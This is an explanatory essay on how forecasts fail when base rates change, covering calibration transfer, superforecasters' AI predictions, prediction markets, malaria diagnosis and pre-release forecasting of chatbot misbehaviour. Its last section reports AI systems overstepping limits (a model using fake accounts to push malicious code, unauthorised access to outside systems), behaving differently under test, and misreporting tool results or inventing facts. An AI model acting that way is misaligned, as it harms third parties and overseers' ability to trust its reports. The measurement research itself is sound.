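Suppose a forecaster specialises in diplomacy, where 10% of proposed agreements are signed by their deadlines. She then starts predicting whether AI systems will reach certain test scores by certain dates, which happens 40% of the time. If she weighs the evidence correctly but keeps her old base rate, her odds are six times too low, as the bank's were for complaints after the outage. When she gives an event a 50% chance, it happens 86% of the time. A new calibration intercept would correct this error. If she knows the new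 base rate but overestimates the strength of her evidence, her probabilities are too extreme, which is mainly a problem with the slope.

### Calibration training moved to petroleum engineering

Oil companies often ask their staff for 80% ranges, such as a low and a high estimate of a reservoir's size. An 80% range should contain the true value 80% of the time in any subject, so these questions test how well people express their certainty in numbers, with little need for a base rate. Most people's ranges are much too narrow.

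Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether training on general knowledge would improve the ranges people gave for petroleum engineering questions. The 54 participants were students or recent graduates of a petroleum school in Adelaide. They first answered 30 general questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, with ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer. The researchers then sent 25 of them an explanation of overconfidence, a plot of their own ranges against the true answers, and advice to give wider ranges. The other 29 received no feedback. Both groups then answered 20 more general questions and 20 about petroleum engineering.

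In the trained group, the share of ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% to about 60% on general knowledge, but was only 50% on petroleum engineering. The untrained group scored about 50% on all three tests. Training helped on general knowledge, the subject it covered, but the trained group did no better than the untrained one on petroleum engineering.

The trained group did significantly better on petroleum than on its first test. This could mean that nearly half of the improvement carried over, or only that the group had an unlucky first test. The study was too small to tell which. On the second general test, a gap of roughly ten points between the groups was only just significant, so the study could easily have missed a transfer half that size. Babadimas and colleagues conclude that any transfer was incomplete.

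They suggest that participants did not recognise that the training applied to petroleum questions, even though the format was identical. The untrained group's 80% ranges contained the truth about half the time in both subjects, which supports the idea that the training would have been useful for petroleum too. If estimation errors follow a bell curve, ranges with that hit rate should be 1.9 times as wide, so the same advice would have suited both subjects. A reminder to apply the training might have helped, but the experiment did not include one.

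Earlier experiments that Babadimas and colleagues review also found partial transfer. In one from 1961, practice on several tasks improved calibration on a new task, but less than on the practised ones. In another from 1980, training helped only on similar tasks. The benefit may also fade with time. More than half of the Adelaide participants had already taken a course that taught calibration, and their ranges were no better than those of the other participants.

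### General skill with probabilities

Some experts are well calibrated in their own fields. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists meteorologists, racetrack bookmakers and the professional bridge players in a 1987 study by Keren. All of them make similar predictions repeatedly and soon learn the results. They could have become calibrated by learning how often it rains or how often a bid succeeds, so their record at work does not show that they would be calibrated elsewhere.

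Superforecasters are a better test of general skill because they answer questions on many subjects. They were the most accurate 2% of participants each year in forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran on world events. Mellers and colleagues gave laboratory tasks to superforecasters, ordinary tournament participants and undergraduates. In one task, they estimated the chance that a person who tests positive has a disease, given a base rate of 1% and a test that detects 80% of cases but also flags 9.6% of healthy people. The right answer is about 8%. Among superforecasters, 40% came within one percentage point of it, compared with 18% of ordinary participants and 11% of undergraduates.

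The superforecasters did best or tied for best on every task. They also drew sharper distinctions between phrases such as "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Some of their advantage may come from experience rather than talent, because they had worked in teams, while the ordinary participants had worked alone and without training in probability. Superforecasters who got a disease problem wrong were about as far off as others who got it wrong.

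These results suggest that skill in reasoning with probabilities carries over to new material. But the disease problem supplied the base rate, and the tasks did not compare forecasts in a new field with what later happened. A person could solve every problem correctly without knowing the relevant facts about a new field, such as how quickly AI systems improve.

### Superforecasters on AI progress

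In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
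|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Over all 38 questions in the tournament, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

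Later forecasts had the same problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with the results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July.

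People who knew the field still made large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a Millennium Prize problem. Todd, who writes about AI for a living, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

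### Forecasters who came closer

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in the field, though usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

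| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
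| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting scores for the first three tests include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents may not have seen when they answered.

The median forecast was nearly exact on two tests, moderately too high on another and moderately too low on a fourth. It was 20 points too low on Cybench and about half the true figure for revenue. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did better on tests because past scores gave them more data to extrapolate. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had not used the trend and had reasoned only that the test was hard.

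These forecasts covered only one year, so they should have been easier than those made in 2022, but the time span does not explain everything. The median respondent in this survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 on another forecasting panel, and most of that panel expected even less. AI reached 94% that September. The panelists had more recent information and a later target date, yet they gave lower numbers than the newsletter readers. Differences in the starting scores they were shown could account for part of this.

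A median close to the result also doesn't show that the forecasters were well calibrated, because guesses that are too high and too low can cancel out. To measure calibration, Epoch AI would have to check how often each person's stated range contained the result.

### Wrong base rates or too few independent questions

A wrong base rate is a natural explanation for the superforecasters' errors. They had earned their reputation by forecasting world events, where dramatic change by a deadline is uncommon. If they expected it to be just as uncommon in AI, they would have made the same mistake as the diplomacy forecaster, whose odds were six times too low. Their average forecast was 9.7%, and multiplying its odds by six would give 39%.

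However, the four surprises are weaker evidence of a wrong base rate than they seem. If the four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' own probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would occur. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If that alone had decided the results, the chance of all four would have been 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who works in 40 fields should expect a surprise that large in about one of them. The true chance is presumably between these two figures, but nobody knows how closely the four results were related.

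The later errors make bad luck a less likely explanation, because by 2025 forecasters had seen AI beat earlier expectations and most still predicted too little progress. Those errors aren't fully independent either, because they all come from one period of rapid progress.

Superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, when it cost $7.50. The experts were even more optimistic, at 0.60 million tonnes and $3.50. Adjusting all the superforecasters' technology forecasts toward faster progress would therefore have improved those on AI but made those on climate worse. The experts' advantage on AI may also be partly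 due to a general optimism about their own subjects, which happened to be right for AI but not for climate technology.

Todd attributes the errors to the trend in AI progress, which sped up in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell between the slower and faster trends. The faster one continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so the comparable next step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Showing the right graph to someone who makes this mistake would probably help more than telling them how often their past predictions came true, because they have misunderstood how the quantity grows.

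People who can forecast AI progress by extending trends may still forecast other fields poorly. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including the arrival of chatbots that write notes to themselves and then of AI agents, but its predictions about politics, international relations and culture mostly did not. Nardo argues that extending a trend line worked well for AI capabilities but often can't be applied to politics or gives the wrong answer there. Because this is a single scenario, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

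The evidence suggests that skill at reasoning with probabilities transfers to a new field better than knowledge of how a field behaves. It does not show how much of the error on AI questions came from a wrong base rate. Measuring that would require many AI questions on less closely related subjects, including plenty where the predicted advance did not happen. An analyst could then fit an intercept and a slope to the forecasts. A large intercept with a slope near 1 would point to a wrong base rate.

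### Calibration of prediction markets by subject

Prediction markets have enough questions for this kind of analysis. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents should mean a probability of 70%. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) fitted calibration slopes to trades in 327,000 contracts on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. The table gives some of the Kalshi slopes by time left until the contract closed. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50 cents.

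| Subject | Share of events that happened | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 40% | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 41% | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 41% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 38% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 24% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 38% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

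Le's formula uses only the slope, which amounts to assuming that the intercept is zero. Under this formula, a price of 70 cents a few days before the close corresponds to a probability of about 83% in politics and 71% in sports. In the last hour of a weather market, the same price corresponds to 64%.

The base rate can't explain the difference between politics and sports, since about 40% of events happened in both. A single correction for each subject wouldn't work either, because sports prices are fairly accurate in the last week before a contract closes but as compressed as political prices more than a month ahead. Subject alone accounts for 15% of the variation in slopes, and the way each subject changes with time accounts for another 26%.

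Le suggests that committed supporters of opposing candidates bet against each other and keep political prices near the middle, while weather traders overreact to the latest forecast. Sports traders have a steady supply of public information. These explanations are plausible, but the data don't show who the traders were or what they believed.

Even millions of trades may contain few independent results. Many political contracts depend on the same election, so if the favourites win it, prices on all of those contracts will look too cautious. The slopes also vary within politics, from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College and from 0.54 to 1.64 for those on the Trump administration. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents, but the average slope was 1.31, compared with 1.64 on Kalshi. Applying Kalshi's correction to a 70-cent price on Polymarket would give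 80% instead of 75%. Le leaves open whether the slopes will stay the same over time.

### How AI forecasting systems adjust their probabilities

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a major public tournament, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Developers can adjust these systems' raw probabilities before publishing them.

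*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten copies of a language model each search the news and estimate a probability. Another model looks for disagreements among them, searches for facts that could resolve those disagreements, and either revises the average or leaves it alone. The final forecast is still too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that models tend to give something like 60% when 85% would be right, and suspect that training on human feedback has made the models too cautious.

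The system therefore multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by the square root of 3, or about 1.73. This adjustment, which forecasters call extremising, is Platt scaling without the added constant.

| Raw forecast | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted forecast | 2% | 19% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 98% |

A forecast of 50% does not change, so this adjustment cannot correct a wrong base rate.

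Alur and colleagues took the figure 1.73 from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting the adjustment too closely to their own test. They also tried fitting corrections to either the test questions themselves (leaving out each in turn) or an older set of forecasting questions. The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better. Without any correction, the score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fitted on the test questions | Fitted on the older questions | Fixed at 1.73 |
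|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 | 0.1076 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | – |
| Linear regression | 0.1119 | 0.1125 | – |

When Alur and colleagues fitted the two methods on the older questions, Platt scaling kept about half its benefit, while isotonic regression, which follows the source data much more closely, kept about a seventh. The fixed number did nearly as well as Platt scaling fitted on the test questions. The differences are small and come from one test, but they fit earlier results on language models' confidence, where a map learned on one set of problems often failed on another.

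A correction learned from one mix of questions can fail on another because forecasts are more cautious on some kinds of question than on others. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.73 would be right for Kalshi's political prices more than a month ahead, where the slope is also 1.73. In the last hour of a weather market, the same correction would turn 70% into 81%, when the correct figure is about 64%. A system tuned mostly on politics would therefore become overconfident if its users started asking mainly about tomorrow's weather.

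The same problem affects human forecasts. On ForecastBench, the question set that Alur and colleagues used, superforecasters' predictions were most accurate when their log-odds were multiplied by 1.72. Applying that correction to superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI progress would have lowered the average probability they gave the four results from 9.7% to about 3%. This kind of correction, called extremising, moves probabilities away from 50%. It helped on ForecastBench because the forecasts there were too cautious, but it would have made the AI forecasts worse because they were already on the wrong side of 50%.

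For some questions, developers can't collect the outcomes they need to fit a new correction. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the open problems. A system has to estimate the chance of a crash under each election result. Only one result will occur, so developers can never check the estimate for the other.

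## Rules of thumb built on local knowledge

Many experts follow a rule of thumb, such as "expect things to stay as they are" or "a child with a fever has malaria", without ever stating a base rate. Such a rule works because the outcome it predicts is common where the expert learned it. The base rate is implicit in the rule, so people can use the rule for years without knowing the number or noticing that it has changed.

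### Expecting the status quo

Suppose a forecaster works in a field where 5% of the changes people ask about happen by their deadlines, and gives every proposed change a 5% chance. The table shows her expected Brier score in fields with different base rates, next to the scores of someone who always gives the local base rate and someone who always says 50%.

| Share of changes that happen | Always 5% | Always the local base rate | Always 50% |
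|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.2725 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

At home, her score is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475, the best possible for anyone who gives every question the same probability. Where 30% of changes happen, she scores 0.2725, against 0.21 for someone who states 30%. The difference of 0.0625 is the square of the gap between 5% and 30%. If more than 27.5% of changes happen, she would score better by saying 50% every time.

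She would see the problem if results came quickly. Across 20 unrelated questions, she would see four or more changes 89% of the time if the base rate were 30%, but only 1.6% of the time if it were 5%. But many forecasts take years to resolve, and related questions provide much less evidence.

*Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* (2012), by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, recommends favouring the status quo. The project was one of the research teams in the American tournaments on world events. Many tournament questions were about possibilities prominent in the news, which made change seem likelier than it was. The rule therefore depends on how people choose questions as well as on how the world behaves, and it would fail if most questions were about changes already under way. The essay's counter-example is a tournament question about whether government forces would take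 the Somali town of Kismayo within weeks.

"No change" can also mean either that a number stays the same or that its current trend continues. Several of the author's teammates gave a 75% chance that the number of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 by April 2013. The number was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day and passed that mark six months early. Someone who expected the war to continue would have forecast this correctly, while someone who expected the number to stay the same would not. Similarly, a forecaster of AI progress can expect either the current score or the current rate of improvement to persist.

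### Using the usual reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one. In September 2012, the same author had to predict that month's change in a United Nations index of food prices. The index had moved by 3% or more in four of the previous 12 months, so the author began with a one-third chance of a large move. Because of a drought in the United States, the author then shifted ten percentage points of probability from a fall to a rise. The index rose by less than 3%, which the author had considered the most likely outcome, at 35%.

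The method works if the coming month resembles the past year. A drought, a war or an export ban could make it different, and the forecaster then has to judge how much to adjust the base rate. Twelve months are also too few to estimate that rate precisely. Even if the months were independent, four large moves in 12 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 65%.

Some questions have no usual reference class. For Kismayo, a forecaster could count how often Somali towns change hands in a month, or how often an army that has begun advancing on a town takes it. The second frequency is presumably much higher. The choice of class is therefore the important decision, and a forecaster who always uses the first class makes it before looking at any evidence.

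The advice on the status quo and reference classes comes from one practitioner's experience. The next rule has more experimental support.

### Picking the option you recognise

An American tourist who has heard of Heidelberg but not Erlangen might correctly guess that Heidelberg has more museums. Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, use this example to explain why ignorance can be informative. Newspapers, broadcasters and acquaintances mention large or successful things more often, so people are more likely to recognise them.

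The rule's accuracy, called its recognition validity, is the share of pairs with one recognised option in which that option is the right answer. Filevich, Horn and Kühn (2017), in *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory*, describe an experiment in which recognition validity was 86% for the populations of Swiss cities but 51%, about the same as guessing, for their distances from the town of Interlaken. The participants relied on recognition in an estimated 66% of population judgements and 8% of distance judgements, so as a group they noticed where the rule was useful.

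In Filevich and colleagues' materials, how useful it is to recognise a city's name depends heavily on the question. They asked 99 Americans about 15 cities. At least 80% of participants recognised each of eight cities, including Istanbul and Oslo, and at most 11% recognised each of the other seven. Someone who knew only the first eight would face 56 pairs with one familiar name. Choosing the familiar city would identify the more populous one in 44 pairs (79%), but the one closer to Dubai in only 24 (43%).

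The rule also fails if the news covers some places more than their size justifies. Among the same Americans, 82% recognised Oslo and 8% recognised Changsha, a Chinese city with 11 times as many people. A person who learned the rule by comparing European cities could therefore do badly when comparing European cities with Chinese ones. Pachur and colleagues point out that recognition validity is undefined until someone specifies the reference class. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports experiments in which the rule's performance depended on the size of that class.

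### Trusting the common diagnosis

For decades, health workers in Africa treated feverish children for malaria without testing them. According to *The relationship between reported fever and Plasmodium falciparum infection in African children*, most children with malaria have a fever, but so do many children with other infections. Treating fever as malaria therefore works best where malaria causes a large share of fevers. It was also cautious, because untreated malaria can kill.

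That share has fallen. D'Acremont, Lengeler and Genton (2010) reviewed 39 studies of patients with a fever or suspected malaria in *Reduction in the proportion of fevers associated with Plasmodium falciparum parasitaemia*. The median share with malaria parasites in their blood was 44% in studies up to 2000 and 22% in later ones. For young children in Tanzania, the review reports a fall from 81% in the late 1980s to 21% in 2005. The two figures come from different places, and other Tanzanian studies found 70% in 2000 and 43% in 2004, so the actual decline was probably less steep.

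A fall of that size changes what a negative test means. Suppose a test detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of uninfected children. At a base rate of 81%, a child with a negative result still has a 31% chance of being infected, so a doctor might reasonably give the drug anyway. At a base rate of 21%, the chance is only 3%.

Health workers were slow to adjust. *Deployment of ACT antimalarials for treatment of malaria* reports that, in several studies, at least half of patients with negative blood slides still received malaria drugs. In areas with little malaria, as few as 1% of the people who received the drugs had parasites. Chandler, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Guidelines and mindlines*, observed 2,082 consultations in two Tanzanian hospitals and found mainly social reasons for over-diagnosis, including the influence of colleagues and early training that stressed the importance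 of malaria. Clinicians who learn the rule this way may be using a base rate from early in their teachers' careers.

In 2010, the World Health Organization began recommending a malaria test before treatment wherever possible, as *Prescriber and patient-oriented behavioural interventions* explains. But *Malaria diagnosis and treatment practices following introduction of rapid diagnostic tests* found that over-prescription continued in a Tanzanian district after universal testing became official policy. Clinics there sometimes had no tests and could do little to diagnose other causes of fever, so an outdated base rate was only part of the problem.

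### Whether people know where a rule stops working

Gigerenzer argues in *Why Heuristics Work* that a rule is good or bad only in relation to an environment, which he calls ecological rationality, so these failures don't show that simple rules are inferior to careful calculation. His main example is the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the best way to divide money among investments but split his own retirement savings equally. When researchers compared equal division with 12 more complex methods on seven investment problems, none of the complex methods did better. They had fitted chance patterns in ten years of data, whereas equal division doesn't fit anything to past data. With 50 investments, the complex methods would have needed about 500 years of data to outperform equal division.

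Gigerenzer lists the conditions under which each of ten simple rules works well. Copying the majority, for example, suits an environment that changes slowly or not at all. The main objection is that people who use a rule seldom know whether its conditions still hold.

Experiments give some support to both sides. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews studies in which participants chose between imaginary companies and paid for each clue about them. In some versions, clues beyond the best one cost more than they were worth, while in others it paid to buy more. Across 11 versions that were new to the participants, more people relied on the best clue alone where doing so paid better (a correlation of 0.83).

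When the researchers changed the payoffs after participants had settled into a routine, most participants kept their old strategy. Neither telling them about the change nor switching to a similar task helped much. Gigerenzer acknowledges this result. People also judge the validity of their own recognition poorly, according to Filevich and colleagues, even though groups use recognition more where it works better.

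People therefore seem fairly good at finding a rule that suits their first setting, but much worse at noticing when it no longer does. This is a particular problem when only the base rate changes, because each case looks the same as before. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments changed a game's payoffs rather than an event's frequency, but the persistence of malaria treatment in Tanzania fits the pattern.

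### Accurate rules that miss rare events

A rule of thumb can also fail in the domain where it was learned. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a security guard who eventually stops checking noises because they are almost always the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often.

Suppose a robber makes one noise in 1,000. The first guard, who ignores every noise, is right 99.9% of the time. A second guard checks suspicious noises, which include 90% of those made by robbers and 2% of harmless ones. He is right only 98% of the time, and just 4% of his checks find a robber. But suppose missing a robber is as bad as making 1,000 needless checks. Then, for every 1,000 noises, the first guard's mistakes are as bad as 1,000 needless checks and the second guard's are as bad as about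 120, so an employer who chose between them on accuracy would choose the guard who does more harm.

*Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, objects that a person who follows such a rule, unlike a rock, can still react to obvious evidence. This is a fair point about a guard who would notice a broken door, but it helps less when the early signs are subtle, as they often are in cancer.

The rule also makes agreement among experts misleading. If five advisers all follow it, they will all say that nothing will happen, whether or not danger is near. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not raise anyone's confidence above the base rate.

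### Combining local base rates with outside evidence

People who know a place can often supply the base rate that an outside expert or model lacks. The expert or model supplies the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the local prior odds by that ratio gives the odds for the case.

In seven of the studies that D'Acremont and colleagues reviewed, the median share of patients with malaria parasites was 35% in the rainy season and 5% in the dry season. A visiting doctor may know that a positive result on the test described above multiplies the odds of infection by 18, but not how much the season matters. A local nurse may know how much the season matters, but not how much a positive result changes the odds. Together they can work out that a patient with a positive result has a 91% chance of infection in the rainy season and 49% in the dry season.

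A visitor who gives a probability instead of a likelihood ratio has included a base rate, usually the one where she works, so her figure needs the usual odds correction. If she says 60%, and the base rate is 20% where she works but 2% locally, the corrected probability is 11%. If she doesn't know her own base rate, someone can ask what probability she would give a typical case before seeing any evidence.

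Local people sometimes know the likelihood ratio better too. One tournament question asked whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the 2012 French presidential race. Her party was reporting trouble collecting the endorsements she needed, which might have alarmed a foreign forecaster. *Raising the forecasting waterline* explains that its author, who is French, knew the party consistently reported such trouble but had failed to qualify only once, in 1981. The reports were therefore weak evidence that she would drop out.

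Local estimates can be wrong if they come from people who see a selected sample, such as hospital staff. Diagnoses made without a test can also appear to confirm the rule that produced them. D'Acremont and colleagues cite an estimate that African clinics diagnose malaria without a test in 30% to 40% of patients with a fever. If a clinic's records show malaria in 35% of fever patients in a dry season when the true share is 5%, a doctor who trusts them will take a positive test to mean a 91% chance of infection instead of 49%.

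The two numbers must also apply to the same group of patients. If the nurse's 5% is the share of *feverish* patients who have malaria, multiplying by a likelihood ratio for fever would count the fever twice. A test's likelihood ratio may also differ from place to place. Where many healthy people carry malaria parasites, a child can test positive while another infection causes the fever, so a positive test is weaker evidence that malaria is the cause.

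Long experience is least reliable just after conditions change, because most of it comes from before the change. A small recent sample can then be more informative than decades of experience. If a clinic gave an accurate test to 100 consecutive patients with a fever and found 21 infections, the 95% interval for the base rate would run from about 13% to 30%. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows that a rule learned when the rate was 81% no longer fits.

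## Predicting how often a model will misbehave after release

An AI company that wants to know before release how often a new model will deceive users has no user conversations to sample, whereas a clinic that doubts its old base rate can test its next 100 patients. Companies have usually relied on tests made of difficult prompts, but failure rates on these tests can be hundreds of times higher than in ordinary use.

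### Failure rates on difficult prompts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave.

| Forbidden content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
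|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 14 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 |

No single factor converts the model's failure rates on the prompts into its failure rates in use. On the prompts, the model produced graphic violence 2.5 times as often as sexual content, but in use it produced sexual content eight times as often as graphic violence. It failed none of the prompts about extremism, yet it produced extremist content for real users.

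OpenAI chose the prompts because earlier models had failed on them, so the failure rate depends on the selection, like the base rate in a case-control study. The rate in use is instead an average over everything that users do:

rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of use × failure rate in that situation)

Suppose 1% of messages to a chatbot are hostile requests, and a company compares two models.

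| Situation | Share of use | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile request | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Ordinary message | 99% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| *Failures per 100,000 messages* | | 30 | 40 |

On a test made only of hostile requests, the new model would appear to misbehave half as often as the old one, but in use it misbehaves a third more often. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because the test contains no ordinary messages to weight. Test results and behavior in use also moved in opposite directions when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. Failures on challenging prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while failures in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

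### What changes between a test and real use

The mix of situations can change when a product gains a feature, users discover a new use for it, or a news event prompts new questions. If the model's behaviour in each situation stays the same, this is covariate shift. A new model also brings concept shift, because it may respond differently to the same message. The same model can also behave differently if it has different tools or classifies the situation as a test.

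The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%) the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models. The 21% rate therefore applies to that combination of task, tools and missing safeguards. It would be a poor estimate for a product with safeguards, and a test without internet access could not have produced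 the same harm.

A model's belief about its situation can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in a test could behave worse than it would in ordinary use, because the test may require breaking into a simulated system, or better, if it expects an examiner to judge its conduct. Without knowing which effect is larger, an analyst can't tell whether the rate of misbehaviour in tests is higher or lower than the rate to expect after release.

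### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a way to test a model on the situations that users actually bring. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
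2. Have the new model write the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real replies and compare the results.

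The forecast takes the share of each kind of use from the old conversations and the failure rates from the new model. It should therefore be right, apart from chance, if users bring the same mix of conversations and the model behaves in the simulation as it does in the product. It also depends on the graders, which are AI models and make errors.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts, misstating what a tool returned, or claiming to work in the background.

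The researchers froze their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before they saw the outcomes. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and improved the simulation after the release. They registered new forecasts on 20 April and did not look at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so they are weaker evidence.

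### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the three releases, the forecasts' median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with the challenging prompts on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six wrong predictions from the prompts were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, while the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6.

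Only four of the 13 cases came from the frozen GPT-5.4 forecasts. A developer also can't know before release which changes will be large. In the other 14 cases, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. But the developer does know how large a change the simulation predicts. Judging by the published rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases and was right about the direction in 10 of those 12.

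A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it (*p* = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
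|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

For GPT-5.4, repeating the previous model's rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5. The simulation did better than this when behaviour changed substantially. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its prediction was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was for eight.

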